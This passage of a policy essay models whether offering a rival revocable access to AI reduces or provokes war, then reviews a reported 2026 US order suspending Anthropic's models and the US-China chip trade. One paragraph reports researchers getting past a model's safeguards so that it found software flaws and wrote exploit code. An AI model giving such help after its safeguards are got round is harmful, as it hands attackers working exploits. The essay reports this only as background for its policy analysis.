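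The terms proposed for sharing AI with friendly states suggest what a rival could hope for. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States give other countries useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for advanced computing of their own. It supports building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in computing power. If the United States offered China access on similar terms, Chinese planners would probably conclude that the offer was meant to keep China from developing an independent capability.

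### What would a military planner ask for?

A lagging state's finance ministry might be satisfied with cheap, reliable models for business, but its defence ministry would want access that helped the country survive if the leading state turned hostile, or see that hostility coming.

| Access | Why the lagging state's planners would want it | Why the leader would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of its best model, without safeguards | To find weaknesses in networks, design weapons and keep working after a cut-off | It could not take them back, and the rival could use them for attack |
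| Enough advanced chips to train leading models | To do AI research on the leader's scale | It would lose much of its lead |
| Tests of unreleased models | To judge how close the leader was to a dangerous advantage | It would expose military secrets |
| Inspection of large data centres | To check that no bid for dominance was under way | Inspectors might steal designs or find targets for sabotage |

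*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains why the leader would hesitate to cooperate even on research meant to make AI safer. Such research can improve a model's general abilities, help the rival more than the leader, or reveal sensitive information about weapons. These concerns apply more strongly to a finished model. O'Keefe worries that a recipient might leave an agreement and keep the chips and model weights, so he wants shared benefits to be useful to recipients without helping them break the agreement.

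Restricting the offer to defensive uses would not remove the difficulty. Clare and colleagues suggest sharing AI for cyber defence, because this could stop attacks from spreading across borders. But a model that finds a software flaw helps whoever acts on it first. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, operators of power grids and water systems can take years to repair known flaws, because their equipment has to keep running or the firm that wrote the software no longer exists. An attacker with the same model could exploit many of those flaws long before the operators fixed them.

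Rivals have sometimes shared security technology in spite of such risks. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides benefited from avoiding an accidental explosion, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. Clare and colleagues note that the United States also shares satellite tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit. In both cases, sharing made accidents less likely without making the rival much better at fighting. A leading AI model could not be shared in this way, because its many uses include military ones.

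Methods for checking what a rival is doing with AI may be easier to share than the AI itself. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine an AI inspector, an idea they call speculative, that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project complies with an agreement, so that no foreign official sees the code. If such an inspector worked, it would give the lagging state's planners some of the warning they wanted at less risk to the leader's secrets, and it would address their military fear more directly than a supply of commercial AI could.

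## When does revocable access lower the incentive to attack, and when does it raise it?

Even if the leading state offered access that eased both the economic and the military fear, it could later withdraw most of it. The lagging state has to choose between peace and war before it knows whether the leader will. A small numerical model can show when an offer would make war less attractive and when it would create a new motive for war. The model's values are invented, so the exact thresholds matter less than what raises or lowers them.

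### Fight, accept or go without

Suppose the lagging state can fight now, accept the leader's offer of access, or go without it. Its government values every outcome on one scale for both wealth and security (unlike Copeland's example of 110 and 85, which counts only GDP).

| Outcome for the lagging state | Value |
|---|---|
| It fights now (after subtracting all costs, including lost access) | 90 |
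| It accepts, and access lasts | 110 |
| It accepts, the leader later withdraws access, and it puts up with the loss | 65 |
| It accepts, the leader later withdraws access, and it then fights | 75 |

A state that lost access would fight late, because 75 is better than 65. If *p* is the chance that access lasts, accepting is worth

110*p* + 75(1 − *p*) = 75 + 35*p*

Whether the offer helps depends on what the state could expect without it. In Case A, going without access is worth 80, perhaps because the government expects the leader's AI to leave it poor and exposed. War is worth 90, so without an offer it fights. With an offer it keeps the peace if 75 + 35*p* is at least 90, which requires *p* to be at least 0.43. The government would therefore accept the offer even at a *p* of 0.45, when it thinks the leader will probably break its word.

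In Case B, going without is worth 95, perhaps because the state has reasonably good AI of its own. With no offer, the state doesn't go to war, since war is worth only 90. It accepts an offer only if 75 + 35*p* is at least 95, so *p* must be at least about 0.57. Suppose it puts *p* at 0.7 and accepts. Its ministries and factories come to rely on the leader's models, and its own developers lose their customers and close. The leading state then elects a hostile government, and *p* falls to 0.3. Staying in the arrangement is now worth 85.5, less than the 90 from war, so the state fights.

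The government would prefer to return to the 95 it had before accepting, but its developers have left and its institutions no longer work without the leader's models. If it could rebuild quickly, it would leave the arrangement peacefully. If *p* had fallen only to 0.5, staying would have been worth 92.5, and the government would have regretted accepting but kept the peace.

An accepted offer can also postpone a war instead of preventing it, because a state that loses access fights late. If *p* is 0.6 and the government's estimate is correct, the offer lowers the risk of war from certainty to 40 per cent in Case A, but raises it from zero to 40 per cent in Case B. A leading state that wants to prevent war therefore has the most to gain from making an offer to a rival already inclined to fight, and should be wary of creating dependence in a rival that is content without access.

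### Why would the state hurry?

In Case C, fighting late is still worth 90, so accepting is worth 90 + 20*p*, which is never less than fighting now. The state can take the access and fight later on equally good terms if the leader cuts off that access. A cut-off might still lead to war, but the possibility of a cut-off gives the state no reason to attack early.

| Value of fighting late | Value of accepting | The state fights now if *p* is below |
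|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 + 35*p* | 0.43 |
| 80 | 80 + 30*p* | 0.33 |
| 85 | 85 + 25*p* | 0.20 |
| 90 | 90 + 20*p* | No value of *p* |

Fighting late could be worth less to the lagging state because the leader's weapons may improve faster than its own. Its armed forces may also use the leader's models to plan logistics or write software, and lose them when a war begins. The Japanese navy had a simpler version of this problem in 1941, when it burned fuel it could not replace while diplomats talked. Monteiro and Debs also conclude that future weakness makes an early war more likely, but they attribute this to peace becoming more wasteful rather than to a late war becoming worse.

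An early war over revocable access therefore requires deep dependence, falling expectations and a shrinking ability to fight later, all at once. If any one is missing, Case B stays peaceful at first. If a cut-off left the state with 92 instead of 65, accepting would be worth at least 92 however low *p* fell. If *p* stayed at 0.7, accepting would be worth 99.5. If fighting late were still worth 90, the state would not need to fight early. Copeland's theory explains the first two conditions, and the third comes from the older idea of preventive war.

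The incentive to attack also depends on the form of access. If the lagging state had its own chips and a copy of the weights, it would lose less after a cut-off and be better able to fight later. Hosted models would give it neither advantage.

### Dependence as power

A leading state can benefit from being able to withdraw access even if it never does. The economist Albert Hirschman made this point about trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Hirschman rejected the idea that trade is politically harmless whenever both sides choose it and gain from it. Both may gain, but one may need the trade much more, which gives the other power. Germany paid East European exporters more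 than world prices, but Hirschman thought ordinary trade would also give it leverage if the smaller country could not easily replace that trade.

Hirschman also devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is among a few partners. Economists now use it mainly to measure competition between firms. In its modern form, the index is the sum of the squared shares. A state that got 90 per cent of its AI from the leader and 10 per cent from its own firms would score 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²). One with three suppliers providing 50, 30 and 20 per cent would score 0.38.

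In the numerical model, a state that already depends on the leader has 110 with access and 75 without it, so it would give up as much as 35, in money or political concessions, to keep access. If it expects the leader to extract concessions worth 25 by threatening a cut-off, access would leave it with only 85, and it would rather fight now, even if the leader never withdrew access. The *p* in the model therefore has to mean the chance that access lasts on roughly the agreed terms.

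Hirschman wrote about trade between pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at the networks that carry money, information and goods around the world. These networks tend to develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. A government with legal authority over a hub can gather information about its adversaries from what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut adversaries off from the network (the "chokepoint effect").

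To collect information through a network's hub or cut other states off from it, a government needs authority over the hub and domestic laws and institutions that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman compare two networks. In financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both demand information and exclude other countries, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' help, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. Market size and military power therefore do not determine how much a state can do with a network.

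A hosted AI model could give the leader both powers, since every request passes through servers under its jurisdiction. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 suggests that the American government has the legal means to use the chokepoint. Surveillance might matter just as much to the risk of war. If the lagging state's officials discussed budgets, factories and military supplies with a model hosted by its rival, the leader could learn that state's weaknesses and plans. Fighting later would then be worth less to the lagging state, which would give it a reason to attack sooner.

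Farrell and Newman argued against liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected dependence in global networks to be mutual and the American advantage to shrink as other hubs developed. Nye also argued that states whose economies and information systems are entangled are less likely to launch cyberattacks on each other, because they would hurt themselves too. The two sides disagree mainly about how long an imbalance lasts. If rival suppliers of AI appeared within a few years, a lagging state could wait for them, but if the leader stayed ahead, waiting would help only if the state built a substitute itself.

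### Hedging instead of fighting

Besides trusting the leader or attacking it, the two options considered so far, a dependent state can hedge by stockpiling, finding other suppliers or building substitutes. An article on interest.co.nz explains Hirschman's account of this, the "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to accumulate reserves and shifts its business to reliable partners, making itself harder for foreigners to influence.

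Suppose hedging costs the state 6 while access lasts, because it has to subsidise its own weaker models, but leaves it with 88 after a cut-off. Hedging is then worth 88 + 16*p*. In Case A, where going without any access is worth only 80, the choices look like this:

| Chance that access lasts | Depend fully | Hedge | Fight now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.5 | 89.6 | 90 | Fight |
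| 0.3 | 85.5 | 92.8 | 90 | Hedge |
| 0.6 | 96 | 97.6 | 90 | Hedge |
| 0.8 | 103 | 100.8 | 90 | Depend fully |

With hedging available, the state fights now only if *p* is below about 0.13, compared with 0.43 without it. Hedging also removes the motive for a late war, because the state has 88 after a cut-off and could get only 75 by fighting.

These benefits depend on the state starting to hedge early. Suppose it waits until *p* has fallen to 0.3, and a cut-off then leaves it with only 78 because its substitutes are unfinished. Hedging would be worth 85.8, hardly better than full dependence, and the state would fight. A leader that didn't want to frighten its rival might therefore tolerate some hedging from the start, even though this would reduce the leader's influence.

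A modest substitute can go a long way. Clayton and his co-authors argue that a dominant supplier loses much more power when its share of an important input falls from 95 to 85 per cent than the change in market share suggests. A standard formula from economics shows why. If a buyer spends a share *s* of its budget for some input on one supplier and loses that supplier, its cost of obtaining the same amount of the input is multiplied by

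(1 − *s*)^(−1/(ε − 1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's.

| Leader's share of the input | Cost multiplied by, if ε = 3 | Cost multiplied by, if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 20 |
| 85% | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 75% | 2 | 4 |

In both columns, the first ten percentage points of diversification help far more than the next ten. But the state with poorer substitutes still faces a cost 6.7 times as high after reducing the leader's share to 85 per cent. For AI, how well a substitute works would depend largely on the task. An older domestic model might translate documents nearly as well as the leader's best one but be useless for finding flaws in software. The state could then concentrate its hedging on the few uses where a cut-off would hurt most.

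Governments and firms respond to pressure by looking for substitutes. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse what companies told investors and what analysts wrote about them, and found that Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by increasing their research and development at home. Company statements show what managers were willing to say in public, so they are better evidence that firms tried to find substitutes than that the firms succeeded.

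States also hedge by evading restrictions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts how American intelligence analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarine propellers had become far quieter. Investigators found that Toshiba in Japan and Kongsberg in Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines in breach of Western export rules. But the article argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese firms have been much better at absorbing and improving foreign technology, so hedging should be a more realistic alternative to war for China than it was for the Soviet Union.

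But a state that hedges may still go to war. After it invaded Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones. According to Clayton and colleagues, this helps explain why the sweeping financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Russia still launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine after eight years of hedging, and its preparations may even have made that decision easier by reducing the damage it expected from sanctions.

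In the model, if domestic AI kept a hedged state's factories and armed forces working through a war, fighting might be worth 94 instead of 90. With nothing else changed, *p* would then have to be at least 0.38 to keep the peace, instead of 0.13. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's finding on trade with third countries is consistent with this. Hedging therefore protects well against a war fought out of fear of dependence, but it removes a restraint on a government that wants to fight for other reasons.

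### Why a dominant supplier might limit its own power

A supplier that uses its leverage freely may end up with less of it if its targets hedge against coercion. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this formally. Its basic model has one dominant country, the hegemon, and many small countries. Each small country can use its own financial services or the hegemon's, and the hegemon's become more productive as more countries use them.

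Events happen in a fixed order:

1. Every government sets policies for its own firms, such as subsidies for domestic services or limits on foreign ones.
2. The hegemon threatens to cut off foreign firms unless they pay it or change which services they use.
3. The firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

The hegemon can demand the whole difference between what a firm earns with its services and what the firm would earn without them. It can therefore gain by making its services more valuable or by making the alternatives worse. It pushes foreign firms to use more of its services than would be efficient, because domestic alternatives become less productive when neglected, which leaves the firms more exposed. Cheap hosted AI has the same effect in Case B, where what the state would have without access falls from 95 to 65.

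Governments in the model foresee that the hegemon would take all the gains from using its services, so they do better to forbid those services and subsidise their own. In the basic model, every country does this completely, which leaves the hegemon with no power. All the countries, including the hegemon, would have been better off if it had never been able to coerce anyone. In the general version, complete separation is an extreme case, but governments still tend to move away from what the hegemon controls. As each one moves away, the hegemon's network becomes less useful to those who remain, which encourages more to leave.

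The hegemon can do better by promising in advance to take only a small share of what foreign firms earn with its services, so that small countries keep enough of the gains for joining to be worthwhile. In Case B, without a promise, the leader could demand 35 from a dependent state and leave it with 75. The state foresees this and goes without access, so the leader gets nothing. If the leader could bind itself to demand no more than 15, the state would keep at least 95 and could accept.

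The result is correct within the model, but it depends on two features of that model. First, every country leaves when the hegemon makes no promise, so the hegemon collects nothing and any positive share is an improvement. If countries reduced their dependence only partly, the hegemon would still collect something without a promise, and giving up some of its demands might not benefit it. Second, the model assumes that the hegemon can bind itself. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations such as the World Trade Organization make this possible, but an institution can bind its most powerful member only while that member accepts the rules. Slides by Maggiori (2026) list the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, so its final form may differ.

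A bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI access is that the countries in the model are small and cannot fight. The hegemon loses almost nothing by excluding one foreign firm. A leading state that cut off a large rival would lose a major customer and perhaps provoke retaliation, so it might be more careful. But a large rival could use what it bought to challenge the leader, which gives the leader reasons to withhold access that it would not have with a small customer.

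### When the customer is also a competitor

A second model, from Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *The Great Game* (2026), covers two hegemons that trade with each other while competing for influence over other countries. Its example is American chips and Chinese AI. Selling chips to China earns American firms money and may help them grow, but Chinese firms use the chips to build AI that they sell in competition with American firms worldwide. A third country that can buy good Chinese AI has less to fear from an American threat to cut it off, so the chip sales also reduce American power over that country.

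The leading state's best policy depends largely on how similar the two countries' products are. If third countries can easily replace American AI with Chinese AI, the United States has a strong motive to restrict chip sales and press other countries not to buy from China, which Clayton and colleagues call containment. If the products serve different purposes, Chinese success threatens American influence much less and increases demand for American chips, so the United States does better to accommodate China. In an invented example, a chip sale earns the United States 10. It would refuse the sale if stronger Chinese competition meant losing concessions worth 15 from other countries, but agree if it meant losing only 3.

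This gives the lagging state a way to judge *p* without relying on the leader's assurances. It can expect access to become less secure as its own AI becomes a better substitute for the leader's in third countries. Access would then be most at risk when it had worked well, for reasons unrelated to military power. Hedging could have the same effect, because models the lagging state built to protect itself might also sell well abroad. Keeping those models for domestic use might provoke fewer restrictions, but the state would give up export revenue that could help pay for them.

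*The Great Game* does not include war. Its hegemons can restrict sales to each other, but they threaten only third countries. It therefore explains why a leader might cut off a rival, but not how the rival would respond. It also supports restraint less than the one-hegemon model does. A leader may gain from treating small customers gently and still gain from restricting its main competitor.

### What the numbers leave out

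Valuing fighting now at 90 assumes that the lagging state could survive a war with most of what it values intact. Nuclear weapons make that doubtful. If fighting were worth 40 now and 25 later, a state that lost access would settle for 65 rather than fight, and accepting the offer would be worth 65 + 45*p*. Accepting would then be better than war even if the state did not believe the promise at all. Revocability would affect only whether it accepted the offer, and in Case B it would accept only if *p* were at least 0.67. War would become attractive again only if the state valued going without access at less than 40, for example because its government expected the leader's AI to make its nuclear deterrent useless.

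The model also uses a single value of *p*, but the two governments may estimate it differently. Leaders who intend to keep their promise might put *p* at 0.8, calculate that access is worth 103 to their rival and see no need to reassure it. If the rival puts *p* at 0.3, it will expect to do better by fighting. The rival may also misjudge the value of war. If it wrongly valued fighting now at 100, it would keep the peace only if *p* were at least 0.71.

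Treating the lagging state as one decision-maker leaves out its domestic politics. Firms that use the leader's models would gain from access and might oppose paying for weaker domestic ones, so the government might hedge too little while relations were good and end up in the position where a fall in *p* is most dangerous. Domestic developers and the security ministries would have reasons to exaggerate the danger of a cut-off, which might lead the government to reject an offer that would have made the country safer.

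Finally, the state could sabotage the leader's AI projects without starting a war. If sabotage were worth 93, after allowing for the risk that the leader would discover it and end access, the state would choose it whenever *p* was below 0.51. At a *p* of 0.5, the offer would be reliable enough to prevent a war but not sabotage.

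## How reliable has access to American AI been, and what would China lose without it?

In Copeland's theory, the effect of an offer depends on how confident the recipient is that access will last and how much it would lose in a cut-off. Nobody has measured either for China and American AI. But in 2025 and 2026 the US government blocked and reopened sales of AI chips and briefly barred foreigners from two leading models, so Chinese leaders have a record to judge by. China's losses would depend on how far its models trail American ones and on whose chips its companies use.

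### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older ones running.

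The order took the form of an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the letter required a licence for every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

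The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. But the department had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and companies had relied on this ever since. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Whatever the merits of the case, the department's long-standing guidance had not protected foreign users, even briefly.

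The immediate reason for the order was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, not a dispute with another state. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had a commercial interest in making the problem look small, but if its tests were sound, the order did not deny China the ability that had prompted it.

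The Standard's *Mythos and the fight over America's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI without limits for surveillance and weapons. The article also reports that the government asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House, to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. A grudge against Anthropic therefore cannot explain the whole policy.

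Copeland's six reasons why a trading partner might stop trading do not include a product flaw or a quarrel between a government and one of its own companies. A dependent state will find both hard to foresee and can do nothing to prevent either, so Canada and Japan could not have kept the models running by behaving well.

Access returned to Americans first. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the licence requirement entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique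 more than 99 per cent of the time. Foreign users of Mythos 5, such as the European Commission, still did not know when they would get it back.

### What did allies conclude?

Allied governments mostly concluded that they should rely less on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off another wake-up call for Europe. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports similar reactions from politicians as different as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands.

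Some of this hedging began before the order. The European Union had launched its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology earlier in June. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries. Many of them must have begun before anyone had heard of Fable 5, though the order gave their supporters a better argument.

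Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not regard the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, since it may have reflected a real cybersecurity concern or been a disproportionate response. He is probably right about the motive. But a hospital or ministry that loses a model suffers the same loss whatever the motive, so a state can reasonably hedge against cutoffs that aren't aimed at it as well as those that are.

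Trust may take much longer to restore than access. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013, the Obama administration declassified many records and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted. The European Union's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States, and a third is under challenge. The comparison with the order is imperfect, because the surveillance was a lasting programme and the order ended after 18 days. Still, it suggests that foreign officials may remember the order long after access to the models is restored.

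Foreign customers could also see that the policy might return. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, said the administration was divided between people who want to spread American AI as widely as possible and people who want to hold back the most powerful models. He belongs to the first group and said it was losing. The research firm Gartner said the order marked the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and expected it to happen again.

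### What could China learn from it?

The order did not directly cut off any Chinese customers, because Anthropic did not serve China. In September 2025 the company had extended its refusal to firms more than half owned by companies based in China or other excluded countries, wherever those firms operate. In July 2024 OpenAI had begun blocking Chinese developers from connecting their software to its models. Fable 5 launched with further restrictions aimed at Chinese AI laboratories. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, reports that Western researchers complained about these most fiercely and that Anthropic soon gave way.

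Because of these exclusions, an American president could not give China access to hosted models just by lifting export controls. The companies would also have to agree to sell. Private American lenders were also free to refuse, and they stopped financing Germany in the late 1920s.

China's official media and diplomats reacted quietly. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported the end of the order without comment, and a foreign ministry press conference on 16 June did not mention it. Chinese companies responded more openly. The AI laboratory Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order, with a licence that lets anyone download and run it. Its co-founder Jie Tang called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable". Thorbecke, in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, notes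 that he set the launch for 5:21, apparently a mocking reference to the time Anthropic had received its letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the release as a response to the order, but Zhipu cannot have trained a leading model overnight, so only the timing and marketing were a response.

China would have to judge a future offer of access partly by how the United States had treated others. As a rival, it would have little reason to expect better treatment than Canada received. But an agreement with China would differ from Canadian firms' ordinary contracts with Anthropic, because the American and Chinese governments would have negotiated the terms. China could also retaliate on a larger scale than Canada could.

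The length of the promise also matters. If the chance of a permanent cut-off were 5 per cent each year, access would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years; at 10 per cent a year, it would have a 35 per cent chance. In the previous section's Case B, where the lagging state has reasonably good AI of its own, it accepts an offer only if *p* is at least 0.57. Over ten years, that allows an annual risk of no more than about 5.5 per cent. One 18-day interruption is far too little evidence to show whether the risk of a permanent American cut-off is above that level, and an interruption does less harm than a permanent withdrawal. But a state asked to rely on the leader for a decade would need to be very confident that the annual risk was low.

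### Chips that Washington offered and Beijing declined

China has had more direct experience with chips. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with limits set by the Biden administration. The chip is not among Nvidia's best but is good at inference, running a model after training. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration protested that the sales would endanger the American lead.

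In the same months, the United States also reversed itself on China's own chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, but it soon changed the announcement to a warning about the risks of using them. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the new wording was just as discriminatory and that the guidance undermined an understanding the two governments had recently reached in Geneva. Despite the change, Beijing took the episode as evidence that American officials would not respect an understanding for long.

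When the H20 sales reopened, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the purpose was to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Hirschman had described how a state could use trade to make others dependent, but governments seldom announce that they are doing it. The word "addicted" was especially offensive in China, where people associate the opium trade with a century of humiliation by foreign powers. According to Phenomenal World, Chinese officials were so angry that they told developers not to buy the H20, and within weeks the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

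The remark probably made a refusal more likely, but Beijing had other reasons to refuse. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, explains that Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and have spent tens of billions of dollars on a domestic industry. Large imports of good American chips would have taken customers from that industry just as it was becoming competitive.

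The H200 case supports this explanation. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell this much more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, although no Chinese chip was as good, and had still not approved any imports by mid-June 2026. An official statement in July described H200 exports as minimal. Lutnick's insult concerned an earlier chip and was almost a year old, so it cannot easily explain such a long refusal.

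Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence. They reason that a country that wanted the best models above all else would have bought the better chip. Bresnick thinks that China wants both American chips and independence from them. He reports that officials told AI laboratories to run finished models on Chinese chips, while considering whether to allow the H200 for advanced research. Officials also told data-centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba were training models on advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

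Bresnick's explanation fits more of the evidence because it accounts for both the refusal and the continued foreign training. It also matches the hedging strategy in the previous section. Beijing reserves half the market for Chinese chips, which preserves the kind of domestic suppliers that the state in Case B lost.

Bresnick argues that China knows the United States could cut off its chip supply at any time, and that a temporary relaxation does not change this. If he is right, more sales would do little to raise *p*. He concludes that strict controls would slow Chinese AI without making Beijing try much harder to replace American chips, because it is already trying. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls themselves pushed China to build a cheaper and more independent industry. Both claims could be true, since the early controls may have convinced Beijing that its access was at risk,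 and later relaxations may not have changed its mind. None of these writers had records of what Chinese leaders said in private, the kind of evidence Copeland used for earlier crises.

### Why might American policy change again?

The president shares control of export policy with Congress. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several bills to tighten export controls, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes. The Chip Security Act, which was also moving through Congress, would make companies verify that AI chips stayed in authorised places. The Remote Access Security Act could affect Chinese firms that rent American chips abroad. Even if the president wanted to sell, these laws could close two routes that China still uses to get American computing power. Soviet leaders faced the same difficulty in 1974, when they had an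 agreement with the White House but not with Congress.

China has some power to keep access open. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that American manufacturers and armed forces need. Bresnick believes that the Trump administration relaxed its technology policy because Chinese restrictions on these exports had frightened it. This leverage gives Beijing a better reason to expect continued sales than any assurance from Washington, because breaking its word would hurt the United States. But American dependence on Chinese minerals may fall before China can replace American chips, because the US Defense Department has bought a stake in the Mountain Pass mine in California and agreed to take its output for ten years.

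In September 2026, as the American and Chinese presidents prepared to meet, each side accused the other of trying to hold back its technology. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also argued for slowing AI development worldwide, which he said would require Chinese cooperation. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls for a slowdown.

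To a Chinese reader, Amodei's essay combined an invitation to cooperate with a proposal to keep China behind. Monteiro and Debs describe a similar problem, in which a weaker state has little reason to trust a stronger one that benefits from its weakness. Trump's remark was hardly more reassuring, because a leader who expects the winner to take everything has a strong reason not to share.

The summit did produce an agreement to keep talking. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Reuters reported, with the next exchange due by November. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Officials who can call each other after an accident are less likely to mistake it for an attack, but such a channel does not commit the United States to supply anything. It might still raise *p* a little if Chinese officials could use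 it to learn of restrictions in advance or challenge them before they took effect.

### How far behind is China?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind the United States in leading AI. In May the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the estimate does not measure China's lag directly, because some are from elsewhere and Chinese companies may have better models that they have not released.

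Analysts disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that it narrowed during three years of chip controls, while Thorbecke wrote in June 2026 that it had widened that year. They differ partly because they count different things. Thorbecke compares each country's best models, and Mythos had just raised the American standard. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to use. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose among many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of traffic among its top models in 2026. That is good evidence that developers find them cheap and adequate, but it does not show that they match the best American models on hard tasks.

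A lag of four to six months suggests that China would lose little in everyday use if it never got access to American models. Its companies and ministries already rely on Chinese models, which by the middle of next year will probably be able to do most of what today's American models can do. Like the Soviet Union in 1972, China would miss a gain without losing anything it relies on.

The same estimate is much less useful for judging what China would lose if it were cut off from everything American, because Chinese developers reached their present position partly with American help. DeepSeek trained a leading model on Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies still use such chips abroad. Some developers also "distil" American models, which means training their own models on the stronger models' answers. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively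 and maliciously. If the United States could stop all these practices, the lag might grow. For example, if China was six months behind and a complete cut-off slowed its progress to three-quarters of the American pace, it would be nine months behind after one year and 18 months behind after four.

A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. If the ability of the best models doubled every year, a model six months behind would have 71 per cent of the leader's ability. If it doubled every four months, the figure would be 35 per cent. A lag that was a commercial nuisance when progress was slow could therefore become a military danger when progress sped up, especially if the leader kept its best models secret.

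### Is China's real dependence on chips?

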